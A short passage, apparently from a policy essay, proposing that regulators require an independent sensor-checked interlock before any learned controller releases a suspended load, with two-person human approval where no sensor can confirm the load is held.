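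A fixed rule would work better for the interlock than for the number of people who must approve a release. Regulators could require an interlock that prevents any learned controller from releasing a suspended load until a separate system, using its own sensors, has confirmed that something else is holding the load. Two people would then have to approve a release only where no sensor can confirm this and the load can safely wait. To use one person in those cases, a company would have to show, with realistic test requests, how many bad releases that person catches.
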